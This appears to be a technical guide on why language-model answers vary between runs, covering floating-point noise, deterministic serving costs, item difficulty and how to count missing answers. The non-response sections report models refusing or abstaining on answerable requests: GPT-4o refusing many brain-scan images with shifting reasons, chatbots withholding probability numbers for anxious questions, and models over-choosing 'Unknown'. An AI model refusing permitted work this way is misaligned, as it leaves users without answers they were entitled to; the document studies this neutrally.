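In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's probability changed between runs. They ran four open models on four types of processor, 50 times per setting, and batched each test question with 1 to 15 others. They stopped comparing runs once the texts diverged.

The noise had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1. The logits themselves moved by similar amounts in all cases, so the difference comes from the softmax. With only two possible tokens, the probability of one of them is

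p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

If the gap between the logits changes by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, a probability of 0.8 by 1.6 points and a probability of 0.99 by 0.1 points. The effect shrinks gradually as p nears 0 or 1, so there is no sharp boundary, and the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.

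The noise grew with the size of the batch but was similar across all four models and all four processors. It was also similar across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, one model is less repeatable than another mainly because it has more near-ties or writes longer replies, not because its arithmetic is noisier. However, each test ran on only one processor, and large hosted models run on many at once, which could add more noise.

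Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise also matters at temperatures above zero. It probably adds little to the spread of numerical estimates at those temperatures, however. In the rice example at T = 1, raising the probability of 40 by two percentage points would change the standard deviation only from 6.5 to 6.4 grams, because the random draws already cause most of the spread. At temperature zero, the noise either leaves the estimate unchanged or moves it by 10 grams.

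They also suggest that developers could predict how repeatable an answer is from the token probabilities in a single run. This could work for short replies if the provider returns the probabilities. It would be less reliable for reasoning models, because the reasoning may already have determined the final number.

### Expressing the noise as a temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a single figure for this hidden randomness. Suppose a hosted model set to zero varies about as much as a perfectly repeatable system would at a temperature of 0.05. Then 0.05 is its equivalent temperature under those serving conditions. The background temperature is the average over all the conditions that the service runs under:

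T_bg = E[Tₙ(I)]

Here, I stands for the serving conditions (such as batch size and hardware), Tₙ(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and E means the average.

The researchers used small models on their own machines as a reference because no perfectly repeatable version of a hosted model is available. They sent 200 questions to GPT-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero, with replies limited to 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of replies that matched the most common one. They then ran a reference model on the same questions at many temperatures and looked for the temperature at which the distribution of its shares was closest to GPT-4.1-nano's.

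One reference model gave 0.05 and the other gave 0.10, so the reported value is the average, 0.075. Three more models were tested on 30 of the questions.

| Model | Estimated background temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.065 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.075, a token whose logit is 0.5 higher than another's is almost 800 times as likely to be chosen, but a token whose logit is only 0.1 higher is about four times as likely. A background temperature of that size would therefore mainly affect choices between tokens with nearly equal logits.

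The figures are rough. The estimates from the two reference models differed by a factor of two for GPT-4.1-nano, and the 32-token limit hides any variation that starts later. The replies about Feynman were identical for 102 tokens, so this test would have given that model a background temperature of zero on that prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 got a zero because its short replies to 30 questions never varied in 100 runs, but its longer replies might still vary.

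The comparison with temperature is also imperfect, because numerical noise can change the ranking of the tokens. A background temperature could still be useful for tracking one service over time with the same questions and the same reference model, but it is little help in predicting how many grams an estimate might move.

### A comparison of 0 and 0.1

If hidden noise causes much of the variation at low temperatures, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 should make little difference. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, tested this by giving models a student's scores on several psychological questionnaires and asking for the probability that the student would score above the cutoff on a separate depression scale. They counted a probability of 0.5 or more as a positive prediction.

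For each of 400 students, each model was called five times at each temperature, without a set seed. A set of five replies counted as inconsistent if the predictions were not all the same or if any reply was unusable.

| Model | Inconsistent at 0 | Inconsistent at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The difference for GPT-5.4-mini was one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points lower at zero to 2.3 points higher. The choice of model and prompt mattered far more than which of these two temperatures was used. The study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, because GPT-5.4-mini's prompt contained two worked examples and Gemini's contained four.

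In a larger test, the researchers called both models ten times for each of 2,258 students at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent for 23.6% of the students and Gemini for 1.5%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate probably rose partly because ten calls give each case more chances to change than five. Most of its inconsistent cases had a typical probability close to the cutoff.

| Distance of the median probability from 0.5 | Students | Inconsistent for GPT-5.4-mini |
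|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | 47 | 47 (100%) |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 129 | 118 (91%) |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 585 | 316 (54%) |
| 0.20 or more | 1,497 | 51 (3%) |

More than half of the students whose median was between 0.10 and 0.20 from the cutoff had at least one prediction on the other side, so the probabilities often moved by 0.10 or more. The reply format may have contributed, because the prompt asked for both a yes-or-no label and a probability and required the two to agree. If the model wrote the label first and the two labels were nearly tied, a different choice of label could move the probability across 0.5.

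The study shows that answers still varied at temperature zero, but it does not show that rounding caused the variation. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, and could not see how those providers handled the requests. A provider that ignored the temperature setting would produce a similar result.

Sending every student within 0.20 of the cutoff for human review would have caught 90% of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent cases, but it would have meant reviewing a third of all students. Gemini was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini but not noticeably more accurate. Over all 2,258 students, Gemini was right 77.5% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 77.4%.

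### What repeatable answers cost

A developer who runs an open model can make its output repeatable by using batch-invariant kernels. These kernels are slower because they must add numbers in the same order for every batch size and can't always divide the work in the fastest way. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary server took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved repeatable version took 42.

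The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode that makes answers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's version builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. In tests by Gond and colleagues, SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable answers. With eleven requests running at once, switching to the repeatable mode for just one of them cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

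Newer methods reduce the slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens as usual, then recompute them in fixed-size blocks so that the rounding in the check is always the same. The server keeps the tokens that match and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. Their system produced 911 tokens per second when one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed shapes, which gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

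Xin and colleagues kept many of the fast kernels but stopped the server from choosing among them based on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server. In the same tests, SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The slowdown varies widely with the model and the traffic, so developers should measure it on their own workload.

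They should also check that the repeatable mode works. Qin and colleagues define a server as deterministic if the same prompt, sampler state and configuration always produce the same logits, down to the last bit. Most of the repeatable modes they tested passed every comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, but every mode failed some on Gemma3-4B. For example, none of 90 comparisons matched when the researchers changed how vLLM split the prompt into pieces. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, so these results don't show how many answers would have differed.

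Repeatable serving is most useful for tests and investigations. If a carbohydrate app gives a dangerous estimate, a developer with a repeatable server can replay the stored request and examine the same reply. When the developer edits the prompt, any change in the answers must come from the edit. Most users of hosted models don't have repeatable serving, because they can't choose the provider's kernels.

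A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as Claude's estimates of the cheese sandwich were. It can also hide uncertainty. If 40 and 50 grams are almost equally likely, a server with repeatable output will return the same one on every run, and the answers to fifty identical requests will have a standard deviation of zero. To find the near-tie, the developer has to look at the token probabilities or vary the request slightly, as Tan did.

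## Why harder items vary more

An estimate varies between runs only if the model gives more than one number a real chance. On an easy item, the model puts nearly all the probability on one number, but on a hard item it usually spreads the probability over several, so its estimates vary more between runs. On some hard items, however, the model gives almost the same wrong number every time.

Suppose that a model at temperature 1 has these probabilities for the carbohydrate content of two meals.

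| Meal | Probabilities | Mean (g) | SD (g) | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% on 40, 5% each on 35 and 45 | 40 | 1.6 | 82% |
| Hard | 25% each on 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 50 | 22.4 | 25% |

For the easy meal, the variance is 0.05 × 5² + 0.05 × 5² = 2.5, and the standard deviation is its square root, 1.6 grams. For the hard meal, the four numbers are 30, 10, 10 and 30 grams from the mean. The variance is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 4 = 500, so the standard deviation is 22.4 grams, about fourteen times as large. An app that makes one request per user for the hard meal would show 20 grams to a quarter of its users and 80 grams to another quarter.

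### Three meanings of "hard"

An item can be hard because the input lacks information that the answer depends on. A photo of soup doesn't show how much flour is in it, or often how big the bowl is. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), a test of nutrition estimates from photos, attributes very large errors in weight to missing scale, since a model can't tell a cherry tomato from a regular one without something like a coin beside it. Even the best models had trouble keeping their average portion error below 50% for packaged food. Those figures measure error rather than spread, but missing scale could plausibly cause both. If many portion sizes fit the photo equally well, the distribution over answers is wide and flat. A second photo or a kitchen scale would help much more than a better model would.

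An item can also be hard because the model lacks knowledge. A photo may clearly show a regional dish, and a cook from that region could give a narrow estimate. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes how a model's probabilities become more uniform when it lacks the knowledge to answer. This also flattens the distribution, but here a better model or a recipe in the prompt could narrow it.

The third possibility is that the question is ambiguous. Suppose the photo shows a package with two servings, each containing 40 grams of carbs, and the prompt asks for "the carbs in this". The answer is 40 for one serving and 80 for the package. If the model takes each reading half the time, its answers cluster tightly around 40 and 80, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. That is almost the same standard deviation as for the hard meal above, but adding "for the whole package" to the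 prompt would remove nearly all of it. The mean of 60 is wrong under both readings. Because answers can form separate clusters like this, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates percentiles of the model's answers instead of assuming a bell curve.

A wide spread doesn't show which of these causes is at work, so a developer has to look at the item to find out. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether variation among a model's answers can pick out questions with a problem in the image, in the text or in the combination of the two. It measures this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen problem question gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). For the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best uncertainty score based on repeated answers reached an AUROC of about 0.85 for image problems, 0.88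 for text problems and 0.79 for combined ones. Answers varied more with all three kinds of problem.

### How an early choice multiplies into the estimate

When a model reasons before it answers, it often estimates the weight of the portion first and then the carbohydrate per 100 grams. Cooked rice contains about 28 grams of carbohydrate per 100 grams, so if the model in the earlier rice example estimates the portion at 150 grams in one run and 250 grams in another, its answers will be 42 and 70 grams of carbohydrate.

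Suppose that, across runs, the assumed weight has a CV of 25%, the assumed carbohydrate content has a CV of 10%, and the two vary independently. The CV of their product is

√((1 + 0.25²)(1 + 0.10²) − 1) ≈ 27%

Most of the spread comes from estimating the portion's weight. Giving the model the exact weight would reduce the CV from 27% to 10%, while giving it a perfect nutrition table would reduce it only to 25%.

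An assumption about scale can have an even larger effect. If the model uses a plate width of 24 centimetres in one run and 30 in another, the second plate is 25% wider and has 56% more area. If the food is also deeper in proportion, its volume is 95% greater. The same assumption applies to every food on the plate, so the errors it causes in a run all go in one direction and can't cancel out.

A model's estimate may not scale fully with the portion. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gave the weight of the food. The models restated the weight correctly, but their energy estimates rose too little as it increased. The study suggests that the models mix the stated weight with a typical serving. If the same happens when a model assumes the weight itself, estimates from runs that assume different portions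 would be closer together, but those for unusually large or small portions would be biased. The study's remedy is to ask for the energy per 100 grams in a separate prompt that mentions no weight, then multiply by the weight outside the model.

### Two photographs of the same meal

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in nutrient estimates comes from the photograph and how much from the model. They used 20 pairs of images, each pair showing the same meal, with ten pairs differing in camera angle and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to estimate the energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt in each meal, using settings meant to remove randomness. Each model received each image 60 times, for 4,800 requests in all.

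Let Y_A be one estimate from image A and μ_A the average of all such estimates, and likewise for image B. Each estimate is its image's average plus random noise, and the noise averages zero. The expected squared difference between an estimate from A and an estimate from B is then

E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The squared difference between the averages is the between-image part, and the two variances make up the within-image part. There are no other terms because the requests are independent.

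For example, suppose the estimates from two photos of a meal average 46 and 54 grams, each with a standard deviation of 3. The squared difference between the averages plus the two variances is 64 + 9 + 9 = 82, so two estimates from different photos typically differ by √82, or 9.1 grams. The between-image part alone would give 8 grams and the within-image part 4.2. These don't add up to 9.1 because only the squares add. Wang and colleagues divided such figures by the meal's average estimate to compare nutrients measured in different units.

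Both models gave their steadiest estimates for energy. Estimates for carbohydrate and protein varied somewhat more, and those for salt and fibre varied strongly even when the image stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to photos containing few visual cues to salt or fibre, so the model has to guess from a wide range of plausible values. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it, for instance by adding the recipe to the prompt. Small amounts may also exaggerate the effect. If a model rounds salt to the nearest gram, a change from 2 to 3 grams is a 50% increase.

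GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models varied by a similar amount when given the same photo repeatedly, but GPT-5.1's estimates changed more between two photos of the same meal. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes were rearranged than when the camera angle changed, while GPT-5.1's changed a lot in both cases.

### Harder questions in repeated tests

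Exam grading is one example of harder judgments varying more between runs. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports four runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 435 geometry exams, each graded on 28 yes-or-no criteria. On most criteria about equations, coordinates and exact values, all four runs agreed at least 96% of the time. On two criteria for an open-ended proof, where the model had to decide whether a written argument was sufficient, all four agreed 88% and 92% of the time.

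On multiple-choice tests, a model's consistency can be compared with its accuracy because the correct answers are known. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question ten times. The table below covers questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, at temperature 0.3. A question is steady if the model chose the same option in at least nine runs. An unsteady question counts as right if the correct option was among those the model chose most often.

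| Model | Steady, right | Unsteady, right | Unsteady, wrong | Steady, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 41% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81% | 2% | 2% | 15% |

For Llama 3 8B, unsteadiness is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. The model was right on about 73% of its steady questions but only a third of its unsteady ones. Even so, about 60% of its errors were on steady questions, as were nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's. The larger models were unsteady on so few questions that checking the unsteady ones would have caught hardly any of their mistakes.

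A harder test doesn't always make answers much less steady. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 64% accuracy on MMLU-Redux and 43% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The share of questions with steady answers fell only from 78% to 75%, but the share of steady wrong answers rose from 21% to 44%.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a longer version of the paper by the same team, explains that most runs stopped after three tokens, so these results concern quick answers, with no room for the models to reason. The researchers also warn that some models, especially the larger ones, may have seen the questions in training, which would make them look steadier and more accurate than they would be on new questions.

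### When asking for an explanation increases the spread

People disagree about what probability words mean, so these words are a good test of ambiguous questions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions conveys. The expressions ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Every model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short explanation. Each model ran at its provider's default temperature.

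When the models answered with only a number, they hardly varied on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and varied most on "possible". Their average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 in older studies of people, who tend to split between readings near zero and near 50.

Asking for an explanation usually reduced the spread within each model, most clearly for "very unlikely", but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano's estimates for "impossible" became much more variable. Some runs gave a number near zero, others gave 50 on the grounds that the prompt contained no context, and at least one read the scale backwards and gave 90. For "certain" and "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b sometimes misread the task as estimating how likely anyone was to type the exact words of the prompt, and in one run it answered 1%. In both cases, the spread came from runs interpreting the same instruction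 differently.

Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also gave more varied numbers for "possible" when asked to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the request for an explanation brought out readings of the word that were hidden when the models gave only a number. If so, the narrower spread without an explanation was misleading, because the models had settled on one reading of an ambiguous word. Ten runs per word are too few to test whether the answers formed two groups.

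The cause is somewhat uncertain because the prompt listed the number before the reason. This order matters, as it did for the confidence scores in Street's study. Unless a model reasoned before answering, only the request for an explanation, and not its content, could have affected the number.

### When the scale limits the spread

The steadiness on "impossible" and "certain" is partly due to the scale. The prompt defined 0 as an event that will definitely not happen and 100 as one that definitely will, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. There is also less room for variation near the ends. If the runs average m on a scale from 0 to 100, their standard deviation can be at most

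√(m(100 − m))

which is what happens when every run returns either 0 or 100. The limit is 50 for an average of 50, but only 14 for an average of 2. A forecasting tool's estimates for rare events can therefore look steady even if the model knows little about them.

Scoring answers as right or wrong has a similar effect. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of the result between runs is p(1 − p), a formula that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies to programming tests. The variance is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama 3 8B ten times on each of 2,000 questions with ten options, at a temperature of 0.7. The model was right every time on 524 questions, wrong every time on 906, and had mixed results on the other 570.

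When answers are recorded only as right or wrong, variation peaks at medium difficulty, and the hardest questions look as steady as the easiest. This can understate the variation on hard questions, because a model that is wrong ten times may have chosen several different wrong options. With numeric estimates, those differences would show up in the spread.

### Steady and wrong

Some hard items get steady answers whichever way we measure them. A model that lacks information can fall back on a typical value instead of guessing at random. If it estimates that every unclear bowl of pasta has the carbohydrate content of an average bowl, its answers will agree closely but be too low for large bowls and too high for small ones.

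In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) found this pattern in eight current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The models used photos taken before and after 802 meals to estimate how much energy people had eaten, and researchers had weighed all the food. The estimates were too high on days when people ate little and too low on days when they ate a lot. When a meal's true energy doubled, the estimates typically rose by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.8. Li interprets this as shrinkage towards a typical meal, though the study can't separate errors in portion size from errors in identifying the food.

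In the carbohydrate study that Diabettech published, the paella fits the rule that hard items vary more, but the cheese sandwich does not, because Claude underestimated its carbohydrates by almost the same amount in every run. Essay scores can also be consistently too high or too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve models as essay markers and found that nine gave reliable scores from a single run, by a common standard for reliability. Yet each tended to be too strict or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 barely changed how strict it was.

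These errors may make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the wrong greedy answer. Other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

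They also tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are divided among the groups. It detected errors that varied between samples well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, because an error that is the same in every sample has no variation to detect. A score below 0.5 means that correct answers often varied more than the self-consistent errors.

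A different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But models can also share an error, as they did with the cheese sandwich.

### How well spread predicts error

For numeric estimates, a wide spread guarantees large errors in at least some runs. If t is the true value and μ is the average of many runs, the expected squared error of a single run is

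E[(Y − t)²] = (μ − t)² + Var(Y)

The first term is the squared bias, which can't be negative, so the typical error of one run, measured as the square root of this sum, is at least as large as the standard deviation. For the hard meal at the start of this section, the typical error is at least 22.4 grams whatever the meal contains. A small standard deviation doesn't guarantee a small error, because the bias can be any size.

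In Li's study, most of the error was bias. On 100 meals with three runs each, the typical CV for a meal was 3.5% to 8.2%, depending on the model, and two runs on the same meal differed on average by 6% to 12% of its true energy. The average error was much larger, at about 19% to 29%. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, variation between runs would account for between 2% and 20% of the squared error. These figures don't show whether the meals with the widest spread also had the largest bias.

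The best evidence on that question comes from tests with right and wrong answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They measured agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and compared it with the models' self-reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROCs in percent, so 50 is no better than chance.

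| Subject | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Stated confidence, 1 run | Both combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70.6 | 79.4 | 71.3 | 84.2 |
| Science and engineering | 66.6 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Humanities | 63.3 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 74.9 |

With eight runs, agreement was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in roughly three out of four comparisons, counting ties as half. That is good enough to choose which answers to check first, but not which to accept unchecked. Stated confidence was a better guide to correctness here than in Street's carbohydrate study, where it was almost useless. This result may not carry over to food photos, because these models reasoned at length before stating their confidence and the questions had exact answers.

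Spread predicts errors less well on ambiguous questions, where a model can vary because several answers are acceptable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement-based measures did little better than chance at predicting errors on such questions. Missing answers can also make a hard item look easier than it is, because models decline to answer more often when their confidence is low, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

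*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three models and found that DeepSeek's scores were the most consistent between runs, but GPT's correlated best with the official scores. The most consistent model in the image-quality test was also not the most accurate.

Asking for a range in a single reply uses less compute than repeating the request, but models tend to make the range too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models to answer rough estimation questions with intervals that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the intervals contained it 65% of the time.

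An estimate of spread is itself uncertain when it is based on only a few runs. *VLM-UQBench* repeated its test with a second set of ten answers per question and compared the uncertainty scores from the two sets. The lowest correlation was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a developer used ten runs per item to select the tenth of items that varied most for human review, repeating the runs would probably produce a noticeably different list.

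## Counting and sorting the answers that do not arrive

Measures of spread use only the runs that returned a number. The other runs need a separate count, because they lack a number for different reasons and because leaving them out can make a model look steadier than it is.

### A working classification

The table shows invented replies to a request for the carbohydrate content of a bowl of rice.

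| Kind of non-response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't provide carbohydrate counts for insulin dosing." |
| Abstention | {"carbs_g": null}, where the prompt allows null |
| Explanation in place of a number | "That depends on the size of the bowl and the type of rice." |
| Range or hedge | "Somewhere between 40 and 60 grams." |
| Malformed reply | {"carbs_g": 50 with no closing brace |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | "The bowl is about 15 cm wide, so the rice probably weighs" |
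| Provider error | No text, only a status code meaning "too many requests" |

A refusal and an abstention can have the same cause, but an abstention is an option that the prompt or format offers. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports 25,380 requests to three models about dental X-rays. Every request succeeded and every reply matched the required JSON format, but GPT-5.4 set a field named "unable_to_determine" to true in 227 of its 8,460 replies (2.7%). The study calls these refusals, but they are better counted as abstentions because the format offered that option.

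The word "unknown" can also be a real answer. Noel, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions*, asked models whether a protein activates or represses a gene, with "unknown" as the third choice. Their reference database lists some interactions as unknown, so that reply could be correct. Fewer than 2% of replies used other wording, such as "suppression" for "repression", and a list of synonyms could recover these.

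Provider errors include rejected output formats. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of three large providers support only part of the standard for describing JSON formats, and none of the three modes produced valid output for company filings with a 369-field format.

### Finding the cause

A reply cut off at the length limit is easy to mistake for a refusal. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on qualities such as creativity. Of 6,784 replies, 932 (13.7%) gave no usable rating. Based on their text, 408 of these were cut off, 395 were refusals, 70 were hedges, 41 were malformed and 18 gave a number outside the scale.

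However, 915 of the 932 responses stopped exactly at the 12-token limit. One read "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional", which starts like a refusal but was leading up to a rating. Tian first described the missing ratings as mostly genuine refusals but later withdrew that description.

Tian repeated the test with limits of 12 and 150 tokens, and the higher limit removed only about a fifth of the missing ratings. Most of those that remained for Mixtral-8x7B, the model with the most missing ratings, were refusals or hedges. The limit mattered far more for reasoning models. All 1,024 replies from gpt-oss-20b were empty with a limit of 12 tokens, but it gave a rating 89.6% of the time with 4,096.

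To classify a reply, the developer should first check what the interface records. A status code identifies a provider error, and most interfaces also report whether the model finished or reached the length limit. Some mark refusals in a separate field. The parser should run next, and only replies in which it finds no number need sorting by their wording.

Parsers can also extract a number from a reply that gives no estimate. Tian's original parser read a Chinese phrase meaning "a", literally "one unit", as a rating of 1, even inside a refusal. Similarly, a loose parser could turn "I can't tell from 1 photo" into an estimate of 1 gram. Tian checked a stricter parser by coding 226 replies by hand. The parser and the hand coding agreed on the category for 87% of them, and most disagreements were over whether a reply was cut off, a refusal or a hedge. Small differences between the counts for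 those three categories therefore mean little.

Developers need to set a rule for ranges before seeing the results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a simple rule that averages all the dollar amounts in a reply and codes any reply without an amount as a refusal. This rule would also count explanations and cut-off replies as refusals if they contained no amount. Averaging "40 to 60 grams" makes an uncertain reply look like an exact 50. It is safer to store both ends, mark the run as a range and compute the results with and without the midpoints.

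### Failed runs and failed items

The per-call non-response rate is the share of all runs that don't produce a usable number. It doesn't show whether the failures are scattered across many items or concentrated in a few.

Suppose a developer runs 100 items ten times each and 50 of the 1,000 runs (5%) fail. If every run had the same independent 5% chance of failing, about 40 items would fail at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40) and almost none would fail every time. But the 50 failures could also come from five items that failed in all ten runs. Retrying would probably help if the failures were scattered across items, but not if the same five items failed every time.

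The developer should report the share of calls that fail, the share of items that fail in at least one run, and the share of items that never get an answer. Both item shares depend on the number of runs, so the developer should report that number too.

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, five models judged 60 cases three times each, and only 3 of the 900 answers (0.3%) were missing. All three were refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same case, so that model has no result for one of the 60 cases.

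In *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, Sozer, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each of 35,711 brain-scan images. About two thirds of the requests failed, and 28% of the images never got an answer. GPT-4o sometimes gave an answer for an image it had just refused, and its stated reasons changed between attempts.

The missing answers also affected the comparison between models. GPT-4o correctly judged whether disease was present in 74.3% of the images it gave an answer for, almost the same as Gemini, which answered for every image and was correct in 74.5%. If the unanswered images count as wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 53.5%. These are 2024 models, but the same problem arises whenever one model answers everything and another doesn't.

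### Missing answers are not a random sample

Suppose a test has 80 easy items, each with a standard deviation of 2 grams, and 20 hard items, each with a standard deviation of 20. The mean standard deviation is

(80 × 2 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 5.6 grams

If the model refuses 15 of the hard items, the mean for the rest is

(80 × 2 + 5 × 20) / 85 = 3.1 grams

The mean has fallen by almost half, although the model is no steadier on any item. A developer who compared this model with one that answered everything would probably choose the wrong model. Comparing the two on the 85 items that both answered would remove the false advantage, but it wouldn't show how either model handles the other 15.

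In real data, missing answers follow patterns. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker posed as patients and asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean as probabilities. The share of replies without a number ranged from 30.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 93.5% for GPT-4o. The odds of getting no number were 3.3 times as high for severe conditions and 4.6 times as high for anxious wording. Severity and wording also significantly changed the numbers given for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. An average of the available numbers would therefore mostly reflect calm questions about mild conditions.

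Which questions go unanswered can differ between models. In Tian's English prompts, Gemma-2-2B gave no rating for 27% of the questions about humans and 9% of those about AI systems, while Mixtral gave no rating more often for AI systems than for humans. These differences almost cancelled out across all seven models, so comparing only the overall rates would have hidden them.

A scale with fixed ends allows a worst-case check. Tian replaced every missing rating of an AI system with 1 and every missing rating of a human with 7, then did the reverse. In the original results, humans scored about 1.8 points higher than AI systems on creativity, and the two replacements changed that gap to 1.1 and 2.2 points. AI systems originally scored about 0.7 points higher than humans on productivity, but with the replacements they scored 0.2 points lower in one case and 1.5 points higher in the other. The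 missing ratings could therefore have reversed the result for productivity but not the one for creativity.

Discarding items with many failures causes the same bias. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments and dropped an experiment if 20% of the replies were unusable. Some of the unusable replies were refusals on sensitive topics, and others were random tokens produced at high temperatures. The rule kept the remaining data clean but made experiments on sensitive topics more likely to be dropped.

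### When an "Unknown" option draws too many answers

Offering models a way to abstain can create missing answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every question had an answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

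The researchers then removed the option and asked the abandoned questions again. The models got about 66% of them right. Guessing between true and false would give 50%, so some of those answers were probably lucky. If the models knew a share α of the answers and guessed the rest, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α) / 2

which gives α = 0.32. By this estimate, the models knew about a third of the answers they had withheld, and about half of the correct answers lost were lucky guesses. GPT-5.4-nano abstained most, on 69.4% of the questions in the harder set, but it later got only 52.5% of those right. Most of its abstentions there look reasonable.

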